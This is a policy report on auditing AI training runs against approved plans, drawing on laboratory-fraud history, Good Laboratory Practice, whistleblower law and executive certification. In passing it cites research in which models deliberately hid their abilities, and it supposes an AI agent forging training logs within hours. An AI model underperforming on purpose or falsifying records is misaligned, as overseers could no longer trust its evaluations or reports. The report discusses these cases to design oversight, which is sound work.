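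Positive results also need checking, since three accusations in the game run by Taylor and colleagues were false. A model might answer a hazardous question by combining facts from permitted textbooks. An auditor who finds an unexpected skill or an odd activation should therefore go back to the data and checkpoints to find its source.

### When a model is better than expected

Developers can sometimes forecast a model's loss closely, as Marin did. If the example's developer lodges a forecast before training and the model turns out much better than 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP should allow, the auditor has a reason to ask for an explanation. Hidden training is only one possibility:

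| Possible explanation | What the auditor could check |
|---|---|
| Undeclared training | Unexplained chip-hours, and how far the weights moved between checkpoints |
| Training data written by a stronger model | The origin of each synthetic dataset |
| Leaked test questions | The loaded batches, and the model's scores on new questions |
| Better data or methods | The amendment log, and small runs comparing the old and new recipes |
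| Better testing | An older model's scores under the same test conditions |

Two testers could get quite different scores from the same weights, depending on their methods. Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of models that had been hiding their abilities, but it sometimes also improved models that had not been hiding any.

A training run may have departed from its plan even if the model performs as forecast. The second model's biology answers make up so little of the example's training tokens that they would probably not visibly affect its overall loss. A test of hazardous biology might show a jump, but only if the reviewer had set an expected score for that subject before the run.

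## How laboratory and clinical-trial audits check work against a protocol

Drug regulators have been checking finished experiments against written protocols for nearly fifty years. Their problem is much like an auditor's with a finished training run. A company reports that it followed the plan, the experiment is over, and repeating it could take years. Many of their rules date from a fraud at one American laboratory.

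### The Industrial Bio-Test scandal

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), near Chicago, tested chemicals and drugs on animals for other companies. By one estimate, it ran 35 to 40 per cent of toxicology tests in the United States. The Amicus Journal's *Faking it* (1983) draws on grand jury testimony to describe how IBT departed from its clients' protocols. One protocol called for feeding two farm chemicals to mice for 18 months, but IBT killed the mice after 14 months and didn't tell the client for five years. A comparison group was supposed to eat a known carcinogen, but so few of those mice survived that a manager substituted results from another study, in which staff had painted the carcinogen on the animals' skin.

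In a two-year rat study of Naprosyn, an arthritis drug, nobody could find the final blood and urine results. The technician who drafted the report testified that he left the tables for those results blank and refused to sign. When he received his copy of the finished report, somebody had filled in the tables and added his name to the signature page.

A Canadian regulator became suspicious of the mouse study and requested the records of individual deaths. The same technician then spent most of four or five months inventing records that matched a false summary table, and Canadian and American officials accepted them. An auditor who first asks for training logs after a run gives a dishonest developer the same opportunity to invent them, which is a good reason to require hash commitments during the run.

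Adrian Gross, a pathologist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), uncovered the fraud in 1976, when he began checking reports from the files at random. The Naprosyn report looked wrong to him because none of the rats had developed cancer, and some rats always do in a study that long. At the laboratory, he found records that listed rats as dead and later as alive. Investigators say IBT then began shredding its data.

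In July 1983, The Christian Science Monitor's *EPA sets a deadline for pesticide makers* (1983) reported that the EPA, the US environmental regulator, had found 801 of IBT's tests invalid. That October, a federal judge in Chicago convicted three former IBT managers of mail fraud and lying to the government. Eleven days later, the EPA announced its own laboratory standards and said many pesticides had needed lengthy retesting (EPA, 1983).

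### Good Laboratory Practice

The FDA responded with rules called Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), which apply to the laboratory and animal safety studies that companies submit to support their products. *USA Population Safety at Risk*, from RQA, a professional association for research quality, reports that a wider FDA survey found similar problems at other companies and that the rules took effect in June 1979 as 21 CFR Part 58.

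The University of Georgia's *Quality Assurance* page reproduces the rules, which work like this:

1. Before the study begins, the laboratory writes a protocol that gives the objectives and all the methods. The sponsor approves it, and the study director signs and dates it.
2. The study director, one named scientist, is responsible for the conduct of the whole study.
3. If the protocol changes, the study director signs and dates a record of the change and the reasons, which stays with the protocol.
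4. Staff record their observations promptly, with a date and signature. Anyone who corrects an entry must leave the original readable and explain the change.
5. A quality assurance unit, whose members take no part in the study, inspects it at intervals and looks for unauthorised deviations.
6. The unit compares the final report with the raw data. It then signs a statement of when it inspected the study and reported its findings.
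7. The laboratory archives the raw data and specimens, and FDA inspectors can examine them.

Most of these practices have a counterpart in AI training:

| GLP practice | Counterpart for a training run |
|---|---|
| Signed protocol | The approved plan, lodged before the first step |
| Study director | One named person who answers for pretraining, post-training and any merge |
| Signed change with reasons | An entry in the amendment log |
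| Raw data | Scheduler entries, loaded batches, rollouts and grader inputs |
| Specimens | Checkpoints that an auditor can use for re-execution |
| Quality assurance unit | Staff outside the training team who can read those records but can't change them |
| Statement of inspections | A signed list of what the unit checked and when, attached to the developer's final report |

The study director may be the most useful of these to copy. Under the OECD's GLP principles (1997), the director of a study that covers several sites can delegate phases of the work but remains responsible for the study's overall conduct. Redwood Research suspected that Anthropic had nobody in this role for its reinforcement learning environments. An AI developer could make one person responsible in the same way for every environment in a run.

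Specimens matter because someone else can re-examine them. In another IBT study, the laboratory's own pathologist found that an antibacterial chemical had damaged rats' testicles. The Amicus Journal reports that the client hired a second pathologist, who looked at the tissue slides and agreed. IBT's president then had the finding replaced with a statement that the tissue was too decomposed to judge. Re-examining a saved checkpoint could similarly produce evidence that contradicts a developer's report.

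GLP also separates changes to the protocol from deviations from standard procedures. The study director authorises these deviations, and staff note them in the raw data. This distinction would suit a training run that restarts 1,200 times. The plan could include a standard restart procedure. The software would then log each ordinary restart, and the director would have to act only when something unusual happened.

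One GLP rule is less suitable for training runs. FDA inspectors can see when and by whom a study was inspected for quality assurance, but they have no routine right to see the problems the quality assurance unit found. This probably encourages the unit to write frankly. But an internal reviewer's note that a grader had received the model's reasoning could be the best evidence available, so an outside auditor should be able to read it.

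The penalties can extend beyond the study in question. If a laboratory refuses an inspection, the FDA won't consider the study in support of an application. It can disqualify a laboratory if violations made studies less valid and lesser measures wouldn't work, though the laboratory can ask for a hearing first. The FDA may then presume that the laboratory's other studies, including earlier ones, are unacceptable and require whoever relies on them to show otherwise. Similarly, if an auditor caught a developer falsifying the log of one training run, the regulator could reopen the approvals of the developer's earlier models.

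Compliance also saves companies from repeating tests in each country. Countries in the OECD system must accept one another's chemical safety data if the laboratory followed GLP and the agreed test methods. But the paperwork was heavy, so FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations* (1987) reduced it, partly by changing the provisions on quality assurance and protocols.

### ALCOA and audit trails

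Inspectors of laboratories and clinical trials often judge records by a standard called ALCOA, which stands for attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. It translates fairly directly to training records:

| Requirement | For a training record |
|---|---|
| Attributable | The entry names the person, program or AI agent that made it, and the person responsible for that agent |
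| Legible | An outsider can still open and interpret the file years later, which may require the old software |
| Contemporaneous | The software wrote the entry when the step ran |
| Original | The developer kept the grader's exact input, not a summary or a reconstruction |
| Accurate | The entry agrees with evidence from outside the training team, such as bills or network records |

Hash commitments help with the third and fourth requirements, but a false entry can satisfy everything in the table except the last row.

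Another FDA rule, 21 CFR Part 11, requires an audit trail for electronic records. The software must automatically record the time whenever someone creates, changes or deletes an entry, and it must preserve the earlier version. The trail does little good if nobody reads it. Able Laboratories, an American drug maker, passed several FDA inspections before inspectors uncovered large-scale falsification in 2005. According to Chromatography Online (2025), the fraud centred on the software that handled the company's chemical test results, and the case led regulators to insist, as they do now, that laboratories review the electronic data and its audit trail instead of relying on paper printouts. An AI auditor who accepts an exported loss curve would be making the same mistake as a laboratory that relies on printouts.

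### What routine checking catches

For many years, drug companies sent staff to hospitals to compare the entries in a trial's database with patients' original records. This took a great deal of travel and staff time but led to few corrections. In 2014, TransCelerate, an association of large drug companies, published an analysis of more than a thousand trials. In those trials, people corrected 3.7 per cent of the data after first entering it, including only about 1.1 per cent that they corrected because of these comparisons.

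The 2025 revision of the international guideline on clinical trials, ICH E6(R3), recommends checks in proportion to risk. Companies should identify the data and procedures that matter most to patients' safety and the reliability of the results, and concentrate on those. They can also use statistics to monitor all the hospitals from one place, and visit those with unusual data. For a training run, this would mean checking grader inputs and late fine-tuning more closely than the exact time of each restart.

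The TransCelerate result is a weaker argument against full checks of training data than against full checks of trial data. Software can compare every loaded batch with the approved list, which costs much less than sending people to hospitals. Small error rates can also matter more in training. A trial's average result may barely change if 1 per cent of the entries are slightly wrong, but if graders saw the model's reasoning in 1 per cent of the example's rollouts, the run would have breached an exclusion a million times.

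Comparing a database with the original records also can't detect made-up data if the records themselves are false. Regulators have found several such cases in bioequivalence studies, which test whether a generic drug reaches the bloodstream in about the same amount and at about the same speed as the brand-name drug. In 2016, the FDA rejected studies by Semler Research Center, an Indian contract laboratory, after finding that it had substituted and manipulated volunteers' blood samples. In 2021, the FDA told drug companies to repeat studies by another Indian laboratory, Synchron Research Services, after FDA analysts compared results across studies and found almost identical blood-level curves from supposedly different volunteers.

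Genuine training logs also contain natural variation, such as irregular gaps between crashes and small changes in speed as chips heat up. A forger might copy a stretch of noise from one week to another, or make the run look too smooth. If the example's log showed 50 interruptions instead of about 1,200, the auditor would have the same reason for suspicion that Gross had when he read about the healthy rats. But the low count might only mean that the developer had better hardware, and a careful forger could generate realistic noise.

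An odd pattern is a reason to investigate, and the investigation can be long. In the early 1990s, investigators at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) accused an immunologist of fabricating data, and she appealed. The HHS Departmental Appeals Board's *Thereza Imanishi-Kari, Ph.D., DAB No. 1582* (1996) describes a six-week hearing and a panel that examined more than 70 original notebooks charge by charge. The panel found that the investigators hadn't proved their case. An AI developer accused because of an unusual loss curve should have a similar chance to answer with its original records.

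### The EcoHealth Alliance case

In one case from pathogen research, the approved terms included a numerical limit. EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, had a grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), part of HHS, to study bat coronaviruses, and passed some of the work to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2016, NIH staff asked whether experiments that combined parts of different viruses fell under a federal funding pause on research that could make some viruses more dangerous. EcoHealth thought the viruses were very unlikely to be dangerous, and offered to stop if any of them grew faster than set benchmarks.

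HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025) shows how the resulting limit changed:

| Grant document | Limit | What EcoHealth had to do |
|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | Growth more than 1 log (ten times) above the parent strain | Stop the experiments with that virus and send NIH the data |
| May 2017 | NIH left the limit out by mistake | Not stated |
| June 2018 | Growth more than 1 log above wild strains | Notify NIH immediately |

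An auditor would therefore have to establish which comparison applied to which experiment. A reviewer who renewed or amended a training plan could cause the same kind of confusion by retyping a limit instead of copying its exact wording.

EcoHealth's report on the year ending May 2019 was due in September 2019 but arrived in August 2021. It described an experiment that NIH thought might have exceeded the limit, and HHS found no evidence that EcoHealth had given the required notice. EcoHealth replied that it had already reported the same experiment in 2018. NIH's experts compared the two reports and thought it more likely than not that they described different experiments, so in November 2021 NIH asked for the original notebooks and electronic files.

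EcoHealth didn't have copies of the notebooks. It forwarded the request to the Wuhan institute, and NIH never received them. NIH also found that EcoHealth's agreement with the institute lacked a required clause giving EcoHealth and auditors access to the institute's records. Daszak, EcoHealth's president at the time, later testified that EcoHealth wasn't required to have access to the notebooks or produce them.

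NIH had better evidence about the late report because it ran the reporting system. EcoHealth said the system had locked it out, but NIH found no lockout in its logs, which showed EcoHealth using the system on 72 days between July 2019 and July 2021. In an October 2021 email, Daszak gave another explanation, saying EcoHealth had assumed it didn't need to file the report once NIH renewed the grant.

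HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023) found that NIH, the funder, also made mistakes by giving limited guidance on how to comply with the limit and not following up on the missing report for nearly two years. EcoHealth disputed that the report was late and that the experiment showed enhanced growth. The audit didn't assess the scientific results. The Intercept (2023) reported that NIH and prominent scientists had said these experiments could not have caused the Covid-19 pandemic, because the viruses used were too distantly related to the pandemic virus.

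HHS suspended EcoHealth from federal funding in May 2024. In January 2025, EcoHealth told the department that it had dismissed Daszak, rewritten its rules for partner laboratories and promised not to research recombinant viruses, which are made by combining genetic material. It also proposed an independent monitor. It still maintained that the system had locked it out. HHS thought the reforms came too late to be believable. HHS's *Notice of Debarment of EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2025) excludes the organisation from federal grants and contracts until May 2029, unless an agency grants an exception.

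AI developers also depend on others for records. A cloud company may hold the scheduler entries, and a contractor may keep the only full copy of an environment it built. The developer's contracts should give the auditor access to these records, and the developer should collect copies during the run, because a supplier that has cooperated in the past may stop. The Wuhan institute cooperated with EcoHealth's monitoring for several years and stopped after the pandemic began.

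An AI regulator would also need to act faster than HHS, which debarred EcoHealth more than three years after NIH first asked for the notebooks. An AI developer could release and retire several models in that time. A plan could set a short deadline for records and bar the developer from releasing the model until it hands them over.

### Where the comparison breaks down

GLP applies to safety studies, many of which follow established methods, and not to basic exploratory studies. A frontier run is partly an experiment in how to train at a new scale. Nobody could have written Marin's mid-run change of architecture into a protocol in advance. The strictest GLP practices may therefore suit a plan's caps, exclusions and testing pauses better than its technical recipe.

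Toxicologists also agree on what belongs in a protocol. Part 58 lists the items, including the species, dose levels, tests and statistical methods. No such list exists for training plans, so a developer could write only "post-training" and consider the plan complete. Auditors could start with a short common form covering compute, data sources, graders and the order of stages, then add to it as they saw what developers left out.

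Training also moves much faster than a laboratory study. In a two-year rat study, a quality assurance unit that visited monthly would have about 24 chances to notice a problem. Pretraining in the example takes about 35 days, with a training step roughly every two seconds, so a unit visiting monthly might see it only once. Most inspection would have to be automatic, with people investigating alerts and sampling the records that triggered no alert.

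Software can check every training batch, which no laboratory inspector could do by hand, but automation also makes records easier to falsify. The IBT technician needed months to invent a consistent set of deaths, while an AI agent with access to the logs might invent equally consistent entries in hours. It could also change thousands of real entries before anyone read the first. Copies of the logs outside the training team's control are therefore more important for an AI developer than they were for a laboratory with paper notebooks.

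Secrecy may be the hardest difference to manage. FDA inspectors can copy a laboratory's records and take them away, but a checkpoint is the product itself, and anyone who stole a copy could run the model. An auditor would probably have to examine checkpoints on the developer's premises.

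## Insider reports and sworn statements

Much of the evidence about Industrial Bio-Test came from people who had worked there, including the technician who invented the death records. An auditor checking a training run may also need an insider to explain what the files mean. A scheduler entry can show that a job used 2,000 chips under a customer-service label, but not that a manager told an engineer to use that label. Staff may also know about work that no system logged, such as a dataset brought in on a laptop, or about a second set of records the company keeps for itself.

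Baker and colleagues list the kinds of employees who would know about different violations. For the example run, a similar list might look like this:

| Departure from the plan | Who would probably know | What they could add to the records |
|---|---|---|
| A second model trains on the excluded biology texts | Its engineers, their managers and cluster staff | Who ordered it, and whether they meant its answers for the approved model |
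| A grader receives the model's reasoning | Whoever built the environment, perhaps at a contractor | Whether anybody noticed and left it alone |
| Research jobs carry a customer-service label | The engineers who launched them | Who told them to use the label |
| The developer lodges a false log | The engineers who wrote it | Where the real log is |
| Chips run at an undeclared site | Builders, suppliers and finance staff | Where the site is |

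A specific tip can also make the technical checks much cheaper. Random re-execution would probably miss a single false pretraining segment, but if an engineer tells the auditor when it ran, the auditor can repeat only that segment for about $170,000.

### How many people have to stay silent

Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini, though the companies didn't define contributors in the same way. A secret that hundreds of people share is hard to keep. If n people know about a deviation and each has a probability p of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is:

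**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

For 50 people who each have a 5 per cent chance of reporting, this is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92 per cent. Other numbers give:

| People who know | Each reports with 1% probability | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 14% | 27% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 65% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% | 99% |
| 200 | 87% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The formula holds only if people decide independently, which colleagues rarely do. They hear the same explanation from the same lawyers, own shares in the same company and see what happens to the first person who complains. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the company has persuaded everyone to stay silent, and that otherwise each of the 50 has a 25 per cent chance of reporting. The average is still 5 per cent per person, but the chance of at least one report falls from 92 to 20 per cent, and telling another 50 people would hardly change it.

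A group can stay silent for a long time. Finance staff at HealthSouth, an American hospital company, inflated profits for years before the fraud collapsed in 2003, and all five of its former chief financial officers pleaded guilty. Managers can choose loyal people for secret work and give each of them only a part of it. An engineer who has never seen the approved plan may not realise that a dataset violates it. But one report may encourage others, which would help the auditor.

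Small deviations can involve few people, which leaves few possible informants. One or two engineers could run the 170-chip-hour fine-tuning job described earlier, and one could edit a grader. AI agents may reduce the number of people needed further. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could train agents to refuse to help with violations and to report them, but note that people could remove this training. Anyone who removed it would be another possible informant.

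### Who exposes corporate fraud

Most of the evidence on tips comes from ordinary corporate fraud. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases. Tips uncovered 43 per cent of them, internal audits 15 per cent and external audits no more than 3 per cent. Employees supplied 55 per cent of the tips. Frauds lasted a median of 11 months at organisations with a formal reporting channel and 17 months at those without one, although organisations with such channels may also have better controls in general.

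These figures probably overstate how useful tips would be for AI training. The survey includes only discovered frauds, and it defines occupational fraud as people enriching themselves by misusing their employer's resources. An engineer may report a thief more readily than a decision that helps the company and raises the value of the engineer's own shares. Tips can also be slow, since the frauds they exposed had lasted a median of 12 months, while pretraining in the example takes about 35 days. At that speed, the developer could release the model long before anyone reported a problem.

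*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied cases closer to a developer misleading its regulator: 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17 per cent of them, auditors 10 per cent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, 7 per cent. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare, where informants can often claim part of the money the government recovers, and 14 per cent in other industries.

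That difference suggests that rewards work, though healthcare also differs from other industries in other ways. In 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee, that person reported losing the job, leaving under pressure or having their duties changed significantly as a result of coming forward. In later work, the same economists estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds are discovered, so a year without tips is weak evidence that nothing happened.

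### Would the law protect someone who reported a departure?

AI employees may have even more to lose. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports a lawsuit by an engineer who says xAI dismissed him after he repeatedly raised concerns about its chatbot.

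As of December 2026, protection depends on where people work, what their job is and what they report:

| Law | Whom it protects | When it would protect a report of a departure |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, on frontier AI | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | The departure breaks SB 53 itself, or creates a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk |
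| California's general whistleblower law | All employees | It breaks a law or regulation |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Current and former employees, and some contractors | It breaks a law or regulation, or poses a substantial and specific danger to the public |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | It breaks a law or regulation, or poses a substantial and specific danger to staff or the public |
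| EU whistleblower directive | Current and former staff, contractors and suppliers' workers | It breaks EU law that the directive covers, including the AI Act since August 2026 |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | It breaks federal law, or the company fails to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger |

These laws generally require employees to have a reasonable or good-faith belief, not proof. But none of them protects a report simply because it concerns a departure from an approved training plan.

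California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines covered employees narrowly. A data engineer who found hazardous biology texts in the example's batches might not qualify, because loading data is not a safety job. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The danger must also be a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An employee who reported that graders had seen the model's reasoning would struggle to show such a risk.

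SB 53 would be more useful if the developer had put the plan's promises in the safety framework the law requires it to publish. The law bars large developers from making materially false statements about whether they follow that framework, so a covered employee could report a false claim about the run as a violation. These developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that officers and directors must receive quarterly summaries of the reports, except for reports that accuse them. Violations can bring penalties of up to $1 million, and covered employees can sue over retaliation.

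*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) notes that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Staff in both states can also use the general whistleblower laws in the table, which don't limit protection to safety staff. In the EU, the AI Office has run an anonymous online reporting channel since November 2025. The AI Act doesn't require approval of training plans, so an employee would have to connect a departure from the plan to a duty the Act does impose. For instance, the developer might be in breach if it left the 10 billion tokens of biology answers out of its public training summary.

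Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, in May 2025. It would let employees who suffered retaliation get their jobs back with double back pay, and it would bar companies from making them sign away these rights or go to private arbitration first. Legisletter's *S. 1792* still lists the bill with a Senate committee. In June 2026, according to Sayidali and colleagues, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In mid-November, Tiahrt was still urging Congress to pass the defence bill (*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, 2026).

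The bill protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people inside the company with authority to act. A private auditor isn't clearly on that list, and the same problem arises under SB 53. A law that created approved plans could fix this by protecting reports of material deviations and adding the auditor to the list of protected recipients. It should cover everyone who works on the run, including contractors, since many contractors build training environments.

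### Making it safe and useful to report

Legal protection helps little if employees can't reach the auditor privately. In an appendix on whistleblower programmes, Baker and colleagues assume that an employer might watch its staff on video or tamper with their computers. They recommend meetings in a building that the auditor secures. The employer would have to send staff there regularly, for visits of equal length, so that a visit wouldn't identify an informant. A domestic auditor may not need all of these precautions, but routine meetings with everyone are an easy way to hide a meeting with an informant.

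Employees also need to see what the developer has claimed. Baker and colleagues suggest putting the declarations relevant to each person's work on a supervised computer, where the employee can read them but the auditor can't. The auditor takes away only a fingerprint of the file to confirm that the developer made the same claims elsewhere. In the example, an engineer who had spent May training the second model could notice that the job list for May left out that work.

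The developer and the auditor would agree in advance what staff may disclose. An engineer could describe a hidden dataset and its location, for example, but not hand over model weights. This limits leaks, but the list should be broad enough to cover unexpected kinds of violation. Rewards could also encourage reports. The SEC pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties their tips help bring. Baker and colleagues propose paying only after independent confirmation, to discourage false accusations. They still consider it unclear whether any programme would overcome a determined effort to divide up the work and recruit loyal staff.

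### Structured interviews

In an interview, an employee may reveal a deviation without meaning to. The auditor should ask people with similar jobs the same questions, separately and before they can compare answers, and should ask mainly about things that records can confirm:

- Which datasets did you add or change after the run began?
- Which jobs did you launch that aren't on this list?
- Has anybody asked you to relabel a job, delete a file or keep something out of the log?
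- Who would know if the team had used another model's outputs?

Nervousness is a poor guide to lying. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined many experiments and found that people correctly distinguished lies from truth only 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing better lie-detection technology, because people might abuse it. Conflicting answers are more useful, but honest colleagues also misremember dates, so an auditor who finds a conflict should go back to the files.

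The developer could give the auditor an incomplete list of staff. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the list against publications and social media, and against the number of people such work normally takes. A colleague may also mention someone left off the list. If company lawyers attend the interviews, staff should know that those lawyers represent the company and should be able to bring their own lawyers.

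### What a sworn statement should cover

A sworn statement is a signed declaration by a named person who is legally liable if it is false. The obvious model is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The chief executive and chief financial officer of each public company must sign its quarterly and annual reports and state that, to their knowledge, the reports contain no materially false statements. They must also evaluate the company's controls over its disclosures and tell the auditors about serious weaknesses and any fraud involving managers. An officer who knowingly certifies a report that breaks the rules faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. If the officer does so wilfully, the maximums rise to 20 years and $5 million.

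The duty to evaluate controls matters because an executive can otherwise avoid lying by avoiding information. For the example run, the statements might be:

| Signer | Statement | Inquiry before signing |
|---|---|---|
| Head of pretraining | The batch log is complete, and the amendment log lists every change | Compare token counts with the batch log, and ask each team about unlogged work |
| Head of post-training | No grader received the model's reasoning, except in the listed incidents | Have staff outside the team search the grader inputs |
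| Head of computing | Job labels describe the work that the chips did | Check a random sample of large jobs and the unexplained chip-hours |
| Chief executive | No undeclared model, data or computing contributed to the released weights | Read every listed exception and question the other signers |

Whoever led the run could also sign a statement, as the study director does under Good Laboratory Practice (GLP). Each statement should describe what the signer did to check its claims, so that the auditor can test whether those checks took place.

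Liability for a false sworn statement should depend on why it was false. Criminal penalties suit people who knew it was false, while civil fines or a ban from signing may suit those who signed without making a proper inquiry. Someone who made a proper inquiry and promptly corrected an honest mistake should face no penalty. Without that protection, lawyers would probably add so many qualifications that the signer would no longer be asserting anything.

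### Did certification change behaviour?

The research gives only modest support for executive certification. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that companies manipulated their accounting estimates less after the Act, but did more to change reported profits through business decisions, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. The study can't isolate the effect of signatures, because the Act changed many rules at once and the scandals had also frightened executives. Similarly, if a developer's head of post-training had to swear that no grader saw the model's reasoning, the team might instead put pressure on that reasoning through a data filter that the statement didn't mention.

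Prosecutors can also struggle to prove what an executive knew. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth was the first chief executive to face charges of false certification under the Act. He said his subordinates had hidden the fraud from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005, even though the former finance chiefs testified for the prosecution. In 2009, a judge in a civil case, which requires less proof, held him responsible and ordered him to pay $2.9 billion.

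### Sub-certification and scapegoats

Many companies ask lower-level managers to sign supporting statements before the chief executive signs, a practice called sub-certification. For a training run, the people who launched the jobs and built the graders would sign these statements. To hide a departure from the approved plan, they would then have to sign something false, when otherwise they might have just stayed silent.

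A chain like this can also protect the people at the top. If the chief executive relies on 40 signed statements and one is false, the company may blame the engineer who signed it, even if a manager set the deadline and refused to delay the run. Staff should therefore sign only for facts within their own work, and the chief executive should remain responsible for the overall statement. Staff who refuse to sign should have the same legal protection as those who report to the regulator.

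Signatures provide little evidence when people sign the same form every month without checking anything. A blank space for exceptions helps. A run with about 1,200 restarts should produce some, so 40 forms that list none would be a reason to start interviews. Each signer should send the statement and any objections directly to the auditor, so that nobody can add a missing signature, as somebody did at Industrial Bio-Test.

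## Who could do the checking, and with what powers

As of December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to require a developer to get approval before it starts a training run. The EU's AI Act comes closest, requiring a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, but the developer can continue training. So nobody yet audits a run against an approved plan. The audits that exist or will soon begin mostly check whether a company follows a safety framework it wrote and published itself.

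A framework is much vaguer than a plan. It might commit a developer to testing for dangerous skills before release without mentioning token counts, data filters or graders. The developer in the example could break every promise in its plan and still follow such a framework. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify, and that outside investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence. A plan made of testable claims would partly solve that problem.

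### What existing laws let an auditor see

California's SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and makes them disclose the evidence, which the state can then check. *Trust but Verify* presents this as a way to learn about the risks before writing stricter rules. But SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit or give outsiders a routine right to read training logs, interview engineers or test models. Its most useful part for an auditor is the ban on materially false statements, which exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The maximum penalty of $1 million is small compared with the cost of the example run, whose chip-hours would total $194 million at $2 each.

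New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and works in a similar way. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but they don't have to hire an auditor.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that the law also sets rules on access, retention and publication. Since the law is built around the company's framework, an auditor would have little reason to open the batch logs or question the data team unless the framework contained a commitment about training. Annual audits are also a poor fit for training runs. The example run lasts about 40 days, so the auditor might arrive ten months after it ended, when the monitoring software had deleted its alerts.

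Two other Californian measures cover who may audit. According to Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, SB 813 requires the state to certify independent verification organisations by January 2028. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering audits. As these accounts describe them, neither measure specifies which records a developer must open. Virginia is still studying how to license auditors.

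The White House Accord, a set of voluntary pledges from September 2026, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies have since accepted. Each will hire an external auditor by 31 December and adopt minimum internal standards for its safety controls a month later. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the dated commitments covers access to training records, interviews or publication, so each company will presumably negotiate those terms with the auditor it has chosen.

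The European Commission's AI Office has the strongest powers of this group. The AI Act makes developers document their training methods, the sources and filtering of their data, the training time and the total FLOP, and the Office can demand those documents. If they aren't enough, it can test the model through an interface or ask for further access, including to source code, and it can appoint outside experts to do this. The articles that grant these powers don't mention interviews with staff, and confidentiality rules limit what the Office can publish from a developer's files. The Office would also be checking compliance with the Act rather than with a plan, so a developer that trained on hazardous biology texts and documented this accurately would have met its duty to document, even if its approved plan had excluded them.

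### From questionnaires to desks in the building

In the United States, outsiders have so far learned more about training through private agreements than through law. In early 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says each company gave the non-profit access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning.

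For much of the rest, METR relied on a questionnaire, which a METR employee who ran the exercise described on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Every question needed an obvious connection to the risk of models acting against their developers' intentions, so METR couldn't ask a company to "describe your training process in detail". Lawyers and communications staff checked the answers before METR received them. A friend of the employee compared this to auditing a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of requesting the blueprints. In the example, the developer could answer such a questionnaire truthfully without mentioning the second model, because nobody would have known to ask about it.

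Testing a finished model leaves the same gap. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and was somewhat reassured by OpenAI's practice of not training against the model's reasoning. A month earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that graders had accidentally seen the reasoning of several models. The access METR lists for its evaluation doesn't include training records, so METR couldn't have checked whether OpenAI followed the practice. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. It didn't use this right to change METR's conclusions, but METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

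In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, and that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

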